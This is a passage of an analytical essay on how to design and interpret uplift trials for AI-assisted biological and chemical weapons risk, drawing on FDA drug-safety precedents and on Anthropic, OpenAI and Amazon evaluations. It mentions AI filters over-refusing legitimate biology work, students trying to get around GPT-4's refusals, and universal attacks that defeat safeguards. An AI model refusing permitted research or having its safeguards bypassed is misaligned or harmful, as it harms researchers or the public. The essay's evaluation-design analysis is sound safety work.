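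Hilborn and Peterman also calculate that if α is 5% and the chance of missing a decline is 40%, managers who let fishing continue after a non-significant result are acting as if an unnecessary restriction were more than eight times as harmful as a missed decline. In fisheries, the missed decline is probably more harmful, because a depleted stock may take years to recover.

For fisheries with little data, they suggest that industry, or a joint industry-government team, should have to show that fishing does no harm before the fleet may expand. In response to the objection that this would hold back regional economies, they ask what long-term purpose the oversized fleets of the past served. Their proposal leaves existing fishing in place and slows growth so that knowledge can keep up. An equivalent rule for AI would require a trial before a developer widens access to a model or removes a filter,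 but would not require withdrawing a model already in use.

They prefer decision analysis, which compares the expected results of every option and treats none as the default, so the question of who has the burden of proof does not arise. It is essentially the loss calculation described earlier. But it still requires probabilities, and they concede that it may not be credible when the data are very weak. In those cases they turn to a reversed burden of proof.

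### The FDA's limits on heart risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied a reversed null with explicit numbers to diabetes drugs. It had been approving them because they lowered blood sugar, but some appeared to harm the heart. The FDA (2018) described the evidence in a background paper for its advisers. An analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. In trials of another drug, muraglitazar, the combined rate of death, heart attack and stroke was about twice as high among patients given the drug as in the comparison groups.

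The trials behind earlier approvals had too few heart attacks and strokes to measure such a risk, so the FDA issued guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), asking companies for positive evidence. The guidance was formally a set of recommendations. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the company generally had to run another trial after the drug went on sale to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If the upper end was below 1.3 before approval, the company generally didn't need another trial.

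The FDA warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. An uplift study could likewise check the estimate as well as the upper bound, since two models with the same upper bound can have very different estimates.

The choice of bound largely determined how much data a trial needed. FDA slides published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018) give the number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that a trial must record to have a 90% chance of excluding each risk ratio if the drug is harmless.

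| Risk ratio to exclude | Events needed | Patient-years, if 3% of patients have an event each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 |

Companies ran these trials on a far larger scale than any uplift study. One, of the diabetes drug saxagliptin, had 16,492 participants, and *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* puts total enrolment since 2008 at more than 160,000 patients. By 2018, eight drugs had completed a trial under the guidance, and none showed excess cardiovascular risk. Several trials found unexpected benefits, according to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*, and these findings changed how doctors treat diabetes.

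In October 2018, the FDA asked a panel of advisers whether it should still require makers of every new diabetes drug to rule out excess heart risk, even when there was no warning sign. The panel voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, and most members wanted changes to the guidance, according to Healio's *FDA committee narrowly supports continued CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). Pink Sheet (2018) reported that almost all members wanted to drop the fixed limits of 1.8 and 1.3.

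The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), recommends a minimum amount of safety data, including 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials and at least 600 patients with existing heart disease. A company may still have to rule out a specific level of risk, but only if something in the drug's development raises a concern.

The FDA's experience shows that regulators can require an industry to prove safety within a stated margin, and that they may drop the requirement once a run of clean results makes danger look unlikely. Clean results with earlier AI models deserve less weight, because developers keep releasing more capable ones. The two-stage limit suits hosted models, because a developer could release a model after excluding a large uplift, then run a bigger trial to exclude a smaller one, and tighten the model's filters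 if that trial failed. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer would have to meet the stricter limit before releasing them.

### Who should pay for a large enough study

Developers' public commitments leave open who must prove what. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* quotes OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic's to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Neither phrase specifies an error rate, a sample size or what happens if a trial is inconclusive. The paper urges regulators to set explicit thresholds, such as a level of uplift above which review is mandatory.

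The burden of power is the duty to run a trial large enough to settle the question and to accept the unfavourable default if nobody does. The developer is the obvious candidate because it profits from the release and controls the model, so it can provide an unchanging version without safeguards before release. It can also choose to keep its filters on and skip the trial. If a government institute had the duty but the developer faced the default, a harmless model could remain restricted because the institute had run out of money. If the default were release, a dangerous model could be released for the same reason.

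The developer also has the strongest interest in a favourable answer. The reversed null removes only one way of getting it, since a developer that runs its own trial can still choose an easy task or unmotivated volunteers. In its guidance, the FDA dealt with a similar conflict by asking companies to set up an independent committee to decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. In an uplift trial, the equivalent would be outside assessors who do not know which plans involved the model.

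Government institutes are better placed to run trials than to pay for all of them. They can use the same task for several companies' models, which makes the results comparable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that developers work with the institutes, which would review each trial's plan before data collection, keep it in a secure registry and combine results across companies. The institutes still depend on developers for early access to hosted models.

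A pooled fund, financed by a levy on developers, would separate funding from control over the trial. It could also reduce the number of participants needed, because several models can share one internet arm. With 184 people per arm, testing four models separately takes 1,472 people, while testing them together takes 920. At $12,400 per person, sharing the arm cuts the cost from about $18 million to $11 million. However, the models would have to be ready at the same time, and if the shared internet arm happened to do unusually well, all four would look safer than they are. Large contributors might also gain too much influence over the fund.

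A small developer might be unable to afford a $4.6 million trial, so requiring one from every developer would favour large companies. One remedy is to require a trial only when cheaper tests suggest danger. Another is to let a developer rely on a trial that a more capable model has already passed. The FDA raised a similar question in 2018 when it asked its advisers whether safety findings for some drugs in a class should count for the others.

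*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a statistical version of this idea, in which researchers would use data from earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run human trials only for spot checks and for models with a high predicted uplift. Few trials exist so far, and they used different tasks, so a small developer could not yet rely on such a prediction to exclude U\*.

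Open-weight developers have less claim than others to a lenient standard of evidence, because their mistakes last longer. But they have a better case for help paying for the trial, since a university or start-up that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. The trial should use a version with the safeguards removed, because other people can remove them after release. An institute can test the model without the developer's cooperation once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to prevent copying.

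These considerations favour dividing the job. The developer should accept safeguards as the default and pay according to its means, while people it does not control should design, run and score the trial. A pooled fund could cover small developers and non-commercial releases that cheaper tests have flagged. Hilborn and Peterman's joint team of industry and government is a precedent for sharing the work, but not for letting the developer judge its own results.

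### Objections to the reversed null

The reversed null requires evidence only that uplift is below U\*, and eight diabetes drugs met a requirement of this kind. It doesn't require the proof of safety that critics of reversed burdens say nobody can give. A trial can't prove that a model gives no uplift at all. Even to have an 80% chance of excluding a 10% relative improvement (U = 1.1) for a useless model, a trial with a 10% baseline would need about 12,250 people per arm and cost about $300 million at the 2025 rate.

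The objection is stronger when it concerns the range of possible harms. M'Gonigle and colleagues admit that researchers often cannot test every type of harm, and that a finding of no harm applies only to the conditions tested. An uplift trial covers one route to a weapon, so its findings are limited in the same way. A developer that had to rule out uplift on every possible route could never finish, so the regulator would have to name the routes in advance and accept some risk from the others.

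Adding routes does not require a stricter α, because a model that is dangerous on one route must still pass that route's test, and it does so at most 5% of the time. But adding routes makes a harmless model harder to clear. If each of four independent trials has an 80% chance of clearing it, the model passes all four only 41% of the time. At 95% each, it passes all four 81% of the time.

Failing harmless models also causes harm. Mapstone notes that in environmental studies, a wrong finding of harm can close a factory or impose fishing quotas needlessly. In the earlier example of a trial with 80% power at an α of 5%, testing the reversed null at 5% gives the lowest expected loss only if the weight ratio k is about 0.37. The reversed null is too strict if false alarms matter more than that, because a filter would delay vaccine research or because dangerous uplift is very unlikely, and not strict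 enough if they matter much less. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, object to the conventional 5% threshold on the same grounds.

The result also depends on the U\* that the bound is compared with. In the 400-per-arm trial, the model passes if U\* is 2.8 and fails if U\* is 2. A developer that could choose U\* freely might set it at 6.5, and the model would then pass even in the trial with 20 people per arm. Reversing the null thus removes the advantage of a small trial but gives developers a reason to choose a high U\*.

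The conventional null also contains a margin. It sets the dividing line at a ratio of exactly 1, though few decisions depend on whether uplift is zero or 5%. The uplift that matters enters only through a power calculation, which many studies never publish. The reversed null at least makes the margin visible, so other people can argue about it. In 2008, most of the FDA's advisers thought a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, and the agency chose 1.3 as its final limit. As with the costs, someone other than the developer should set U\* before the trial starts. If the researchers also publish the upper bound, readers who think 2.8 is too high can apply a stricter limit to the same data.

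## Acting when dangerous uplift is neither shown nor excluded

Some trials will reject neither starting assumption, because their data are compatible with both no uplift and uplift as large as U\*. The developer must still decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A precautionary default is a rule, set before the trial, for what the developer will do in that case.

The rule matters most when trials are small. In the earlier example, U\* is a doubling from 10% to 20% and each arm has 155 people. A gap above 6.6 points rejects the conventional null, and a gap below 3.4 points rejects the reversed null. About 15% of trials fall between the two cut-offs and are inconclusive. With 55 people per arm, the median size that Paskov and colleagues found, about half of trials are inconclusive. With 271 per arm, the two cut-offs meet, so every result rejects one of the two nulls.

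These percentages are the same for a useless model as for one that doubles success, so learning only that a trial was inconclusive doesn't change the odds that the model is dangerous. A developer that treats "inconclusive" as mildly reassuring is therefore mistaken, though a gap near the top of the range does suggest more danger than one near the bottom.

### What a developer can do by default

The most cautious default is to keep safeguards on until a trial excludes uplift of U\*, which applies the reversed null. This reduces misses, but if the model is harmless, its users must put up with any drawbacks of the filters until someone runs a large enough trial.

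A second option is to turn on safeguards only if a cheaper test gives a warning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which show that a model is below a level of concern, from "rule-in" tests, which show that it has crossed that level and usually need human participants. For two long virology tasks that the model performed alone, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out danger, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as requiring more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

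Warning tests produce fewer false alarms than permanent safeguards only if harmless models can pass them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models now score near the maximum on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. If a high score triggers the warning and every new model gets one, the test has the same effect as leaving safeguards on.

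In Amazon's study of weapons planning, experts rated the quality of the model's instructions, and the warning threshold was an expert-level rating in at least 10% of cases. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the model exceeded the warning threshold for all four kinds of weapon, with rates from 19% for biological plans to 69% for chemical ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A developer that used this threshold as its trigger would have added safeguards for all four. Three of those warnings might have been false alarms, though the study's small groups could also have hidden real uplift.

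Limited access keeps the filters on for the public and exempts vetted users. This reduces the harm from a false alarm but not the chance of one. The developer has to pay for the vetting, and an exempt account could help an attacker.

Finally, a developer can release the model without extra safeguards and commit to retesting it by a fixed date, though this suits only hosted models. The retest limits how long a false negative goes uncorrected, and users are spared any needless filters in the meantime, but attackers have unfiltered access until then.

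The table compares these options over six months. It uses the earlier invented figures of $72 million for a false alarm and 250 expected deaths, or about $2.2 billion, for a miss. It assumes that the warning test flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones. It also assumes that exemptions save biologists 60% of the lost hours but allow 1% of the averted harm to occur, and that the retest gives the right answer after two months. The figures exclude the cost of testing and vetting.

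| Default after an inconclusive trial | Effect on errors | Expected loss if a doubling has a 10% chance | Expected loss if it has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without extra safeguards | None | $219 million | $22 million |
| Safeguards until uplift is excluded | Fewer misses | $65 million | $71 million |
| Safeguards if a warning test is positive | Fewer misses, with fewer false alarms than permanent safeguards | $37 million | $30 million |
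| Safeguards with exemptions for vetted users | Fewer misses, with less harm from each false alarm | $28 million | $29 million |
| Release with a retest after two months | Shorter misses | $73 million | $7 million |

The retest is the most expensive of the four precautions at a 10% chance and the cheapest at 1%. Two months is optimistic for a retest, because participants in the 2025 trial with novices spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and preparing the trial took much longer. A retest that takes six months prevents none of the harm in the table.

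### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. In May 2025, it required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, as a precaution, the policy also required these safeguards for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that level of capability.

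The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 was very small, with 8 to 10 people per group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and the others also used a Claude model without safeguards. The internet group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group scored 63% ± 13%. These averages gave uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan had critical failures.

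Both ratios were below Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8. The strength of this evidence depends on what the ± figures mean. The table gives the 95% upper bound on U under three common readings, with nine people per group.

| Meaning of ± | Upper bound for Opus 4 | Upper bound for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Margin of a 95% confidence interval | 4.0 | 2.77 |
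| One standard error | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The trial fails to exclude an uplift of 2.8 for Opus 4 under any of the three readings. Even under the narrowest, it would have needed about 82 people per group, with the same average scores, to lower the upper bound to 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the trial excludes an uplift of 2.8 under two of the three readings, one of them only narrowly. These bounds are rough and probably too low, because the approximation understates the uncertainty in such small groups.

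The trial showed uplift in plan quality. The 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and the internet group is at least two standard errors wide on all three readings. It remained unclear whether that uplift was large enough to be dangerous. Anthropic published no upper bound and said only that the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Its other evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte reported that the model substantially increased risk at some steps toward a weapon but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for its predecessor and a threshold of 27. None of the models tested could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

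Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous top model, to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not tests had shown the need, so the trial result did not prompt them. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they might be required and expected to have to refine them. If Opus 4 had scored 1.5, Anthropic might still have launched it with the same filters.

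Anthropic measured the quality of written plans and the model's performance on laboratory-related tasks, and it gathered specialists' opinions. Its thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from a threat analysis, so they rest on assumptions about how plan quality translates into attacks. The company said it was unsure how uplift in a test carries over to the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It concluded from its tests that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The company planned more testing because the Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model, but it did not expect the results to change that conclusion.

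By 2026, Anthropic was treating its newer models as having reached the chemical and biological threshold CB-1 but not the next one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The doubt was now about a higher threshold than it had been for Opus 4.

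*Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores in a virology uplift trial of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using that model. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4 a year before. But the two trials set different tasks, and a ratio means little without knowledge of the task, so the match doesn't mean the models were equally dangerous.

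### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks there. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. But earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together put a model over it even if none looked important alone.

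That argument addresses a weakness of testing each model against the last one. Suppose each new model raises U by 20% over its predecessor. A trial comparing neighbouring models would need thousands of people to detect the difference, yet after four models the uplift would have doubled. But the argument can't be used to identify which model crossed the line, and it would justify safeguards on any model in a rising series.

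OpenAI's evidence on ChatGPT agent's capability came from exams and expert judgement. The model did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, though all the models beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours using a version without safeguards and judged that it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields. They thought complete beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgement.

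OpenAI did test novices, but with the product's safeguards on. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour written quizzes about anthrax and the plant poison abrin, with or without ChatGPT agent.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

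OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. It then tested whether the effect was larger than that, got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, and concluded that the agent had no large effect. A non-significant result on that test cannot exclude a large effect. To exclude one, OpenAI needed to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the effect is at least 0.6. With one-sided tests, the p-values for that null are 1 minus the reported values, or about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The data therefore count against a large effect, clearly for anthrax and only just for abrin.

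The quizzes provide little evidence about a smaller effect, or about what the model could do with its safeguards removed. OpenAI used them as reassurance about its safeguards, but based its decision to activate those safeguards on the exams, the experts and an assumption about cumulative progress. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons.

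OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats the decision in nearly the same words for the company's next major model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the original classification. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that other developers also act without definitive evidence.

### The case for safeguards before the results

Righetti, who wrote the METR post on the 2025 laboratory trial, makes the most detailed case for acting early. Developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial takes months. A developer that starts building filters only after a trial finds danger adds the building time to the delay. Righetti therefore separates the date when a company should start developing safeguards from the date when those safeguards must work reliably.

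Suppose a hosted model doubles success, so that a miss leads to 250 expected deaths every six months. If the trial takes a year and the filters take four months to build, waiting for the result before building them leads to about 667 expected deaths. Having the filters ready when the trial ends reduces that to 500, and switching them on at release avoids all of them. Most of the benefit in this example comes from switching the filters on early. Righetti argues mainly for building them early, which is easier to defend because filters burden nobody while they are off.

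Experience supports his claim that safeguards need a trial run. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of ChatGPT agent's defences over four rounds and found seven universal attacks, which are techniques that reliably defeat a system's safeguards. OpenAI fixed all seven, and it had already tried versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models that it rated below High. Anthropic reported that it cut needless refusals considerably between research and launch. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and the refusals that users of Claude Fable 5 complained about in 2026 suggest that use does not always make filters more precise.

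### Harm from precaution itself

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, gives no guidance, because it would also forbid precautions, which carry risks of their own. In the invented figures, for example, six months of filters on an AI model are worthwhile if the chance of a doubling is above about 3%. If the filters also delay a treatment that saves 500 people a year, the chance has to be above about 51%. A developer that counts only the lives lost to attacks would keep the filters on in both cases.

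Sunstein's argument refutes a rule to avoid every serious risk, but not a default that compares the expected harm on both sides, as long as the comparison includes the harm from delayed medicine. The developer can also choose a less damaging precaution, such as a narrower filter or exemptions for vetted users.

The damage filters do depends partly on how they are designed. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI safety executive said detection needed "near perfection", and the company tuned its monitors to catch as much as possible. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitor that decides whether biological content is dangerous caught about 84% of the dangerous cases, but about 35% of the cases it flagged were acceptable. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline questions, so these rates do not show how often a typical biologist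 is refused.

Exemptions relieve some of this burden. OpenAI planned to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weapons. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes wider access of this kind in its strategy. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with and that had passed checks on their legitimacy and security. A large drug company can easily meet those conditions, but the researcher who ran into safeguards while designing a Lassa fever vaccine might not. A fair scheme therefore needs a way for people unknown to the AI developer to apply, with a deadline for answering them.

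### Conditions for lifting safeguards

If safeguards stay on whatever a trial finds, nobody has a reason to pay for the trial. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It gave no date for deciding and did not say what result would be enough. A developer that commits to neither can keep its safeguards indefinitely without learning whether they are needed.

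To fix this, a developer could promise in advance to remove a filter if a trial with at least 184 people per arm, on a task approved by outside experts, puts the upper bound on U below 2.8. Such a trial would cost about $4.6 million at the 2025 rate, while six months of needless filters cost $72 million in the invented example. The trial is therefore worth running if it has more than about a 6% chance of getting the filters removed for six months. But most of the $72 million is biologists' time, which the developer doesn't pay for, so the developer may still prefer to do nothing. This is another reason for a pooled fund to finance some trials.

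A condition tied to one model may also come too late, because users may have moved on to a newer model by the time a trial clears the old one. The condition should cover every later model that scores no higher than the tested one on agreed warning tests, provided those tests have not saturated.

Expiry dates push a developer to decide, but their effect depends on what expires. A developer can simply wait out safeguards that lapse after a year, whereas if its permission to release without safeguards lapses, it has to run the retest or turn the safeguards on. For a danger that could kill many people, it makes sense to let permissions expire but keep restrictions in place, subject to public review. Reviewers would have to report the losses from false alarms so far and either fund a trial or explain why none is worthwhile. They could still renew a restriction indefinitely, but they would have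 to justify each renewal.

### Defaults under competition

A company can change a default that it set for itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Its May 2025 policy contained no public definition of the fourth level, although the company was treating Opus 4 as a third-level model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

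Considering rivals' models makes some sense, because one more model adds little danger if attackers already have an equally capable one without safeguards. This reasoning fails if the rival's model has working filters. It also fails if each company relies on its own judgement that the other's model is similar, because two developers could then each cite the other while both removed their safeguards. A sound exception would require an outside body to confirm that the rival's model gives the same help to someone trying to misuse it.

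Outsiders would need access to check this, and they often can't verify even much simpler claims. A critical post, *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, complains that OpenAI did not say whether it had implemented the security controls its framework required at the High level, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it had. Regulators could require the same default of every developer, which would remove the advantage of being the first to drop it. Until they do, a developer can at least commit to announcing any change to its default before the release it affects, and to stating whether new evidence or a competitor's launch prompted the change.

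## Analysis choices that raise the chance of a miss

Researchers usually calculate a trial's miss rate as if they would run a single test. In practice, they may run dozens and tighten the significance threshold for each one. They may also require a statistically significant result to show a minimum gain, or require two comparisons to agree. Each of these choices makes false alarms rarer but misses more common, so a trial planned with a 12% miss rate can end up with a 60% miss rate even if no participants drop out.

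### What a correction for many tests costs

If a model provides no uplift, a one-sided test at 5% has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives an example with ten independent outcomes, where a 2.5% chance of a false claim of benefit on each gives a 22% chance of at least one. Outcomes measured on the same people are usually correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

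The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. With 50 tests and an overall α of 5%, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.1%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, regardless of how the tests are related.

Suppose a trial has 25 people per arm and the model raises scores on one task by 0.8 standard deviations (d = 0.8), conventionally a large effect. The expected gap between the arms is 0.8 × √(25/2), or 2.83 standard errors. Without a correction, the cut-off is 1.64 standard errors and the power is 88%. Correcting for 50 tests raises the cut-off to 3.09 and lowers the power to 40%. These figures use the normal approximation, and an exact calculation gives 87% and 34%. Restoring 88% power would take about 57 people per arm. For a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5), the correction lowers the power from 55% to 9%.

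A correction therefore implies a judgement about which error is worse, as *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* points out. For the single test above, that judgement is strong. Under the cut-off formula from the section on costs and priors, a cut-off of 3.09 gives the lowest expected loss only if the weight ratio k is about 114, compared with about 1.9 for the uncorrected cut-off.

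A ratio of 114 can be reasonable. If a team expects only one of its 50 comparisons to reflect a real effect, the prior odds contribute a factor of 49, and the correction is appropriate if a false alarm is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. Geneticists who scan thousands of genes may be in that position. An uplift team usually isn't, because a model that helps at one stage of a task will often help at others, and a miss is probably worse than a false alarm. In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) attribute the whole dispute over corrections to such differences.

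### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a trial of whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped people find information about creating biological threats. The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, so each of the four arms had 25 people. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students with GPT-4 had the standard version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals.

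Each participant attempted five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10 without knowing which answers had involved the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
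| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI ran one-sided tests on every measure, for each task and each group, with a Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant under these tests or under a second type of test. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The power example above assumes 50 tests (five measures × five tasks × two groups) because OpenAI did not state the number it corrected for.

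OpenAI noted in a footnote to the accuracy result that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. It gave no p-value and did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

OpenAI said that its trial, with 100 participants, could detect only very large effects, and that it had kept the number down because of cost, time and the danger of teaching more people about biological threats. It also warned that much of modern statistics aims to minimise false positives, although "false negatives are potentially much more costly" when the purpose is to warn of danger. The correction OpenAI applied to its own results was still one that aims to minimise false positives.

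### Marcus's criticism and the case for correcting

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and therefore underreported the risk. He wrote that researchers use the Bonferroni correction to guard against someone trying many comparisons with no hypothesis in mind and reporting the one that worked. In his view, OpenAI needed no correction because it had one obvious question from the start: whether the model made people more accurate. He asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which the researchers would publicly commit to before collecting data.

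Marcus also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks when OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tasks were independent, that would happen one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so a group that happened to contain better biologists would tend to do better on all five. If people's scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the group with GPT-4 would do better on all five about one time in six, even if the model didn't help.

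He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded on the formulation task, compared with one of 25 without it. An exact one-sided test of this fourfold difference gives a p-value of about 17%, and the comparison is one of several he could have picked.

His objection to the 8-out-of-10 threshold itself is stronger, because turning a score into a pass or a fail discards information. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people reach the threshold, as on the formulation task, this loses about as much information as discarding two-thirds of the participants.

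The scoring rules may also have hidden some uplift. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who found nothing.

One reason to correct for multiple tests is that researchers can choose which outcome to emphasize after they see the data. Total accuracy was one of several totals that OpenAI could have tested, for either group or for both together, and OpenAI did not say that it had chosen this outcome as its main one beforehand. If it had looked at every total and then picked the one with the largest effect, an uncorrected p-value would exaggerate the evidence. The problem arises with far fewer than 50 tests. In simulations of reading experiments, *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors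 in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements* (2015) finds that corrections are necessary with only four measures, and that Bonferroni reduces power by less than about 20%. The loss is similar in the example above, where a correction for four tests would lower the power from 88% to 72%.

Both arguments lead to naming one main outcome before the trial. A team that does this needs no correction for that outcome, and nobody can accuse the team of picking it afterwards. OpenAI's footnote shows that the study's answer depended on a choice the company could have fixed in advance.

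The better choice depends on where the model helps. The next table again assumes 25 people per arm, and a correlation of 0.3 between people's scores on different tasks.

| True effect of the model | Power of one test of the total score at 5% | Chance that at least one of five tasks passes at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.4 on each of five tasks | 69% | at most 21% |
| d = 0.8 on one task, none on the others | 21% | 40% |

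A total score is much better than separate tests at detecting help spread across all the tasks, which probably explains why OpenAI's total passed when the separate tests did not. It is worse at detecting help with a single task, which matters if that task is the one that usually stops attackers.

### Amazon's rule for material uplift

In its 2026 study of 527 participants, Amazon went further than OpenAI by fixing a complete decision rule before the data came in. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports two comparisons for each kind of weapon. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans written with the model and plans written with only the internet. "Revisionist uplift" is the improvement when some of the internet-only participants revised their plans with the model on a second day.

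Technical experts scored the accuracy, completeness and likely success of each stage. Specialists in terrorist operations judged whether security forces would interrupt each stage and whether its non-scientific part would succeed. Each panel also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver a weapon and the chance that it would cause mass casualties. A plan with five scored stages therefore has 29 measures.

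The criterion for material uplift described earlier, a gain of at least 10% of the scale that stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction, in both comparisons, had to be met on only one measure. Amazon's overall finding of uplift required three further criteria:

- Experts had to rate at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as expert level.
- More than 70% of those plans had to involve interactive scientific instruction from the model, which Amazon identified by keywords.
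- The plans' estimated chances of success had to exceed a threshold based on past attempts by real attackers.

The table gives the results, with the thresholds for the last criterion in brackets. For nuclear plans, delivery means stealing and smuggling the material.

| Weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level plans | Plans with scientific instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
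|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97% | 8% (17%) | not assessed |

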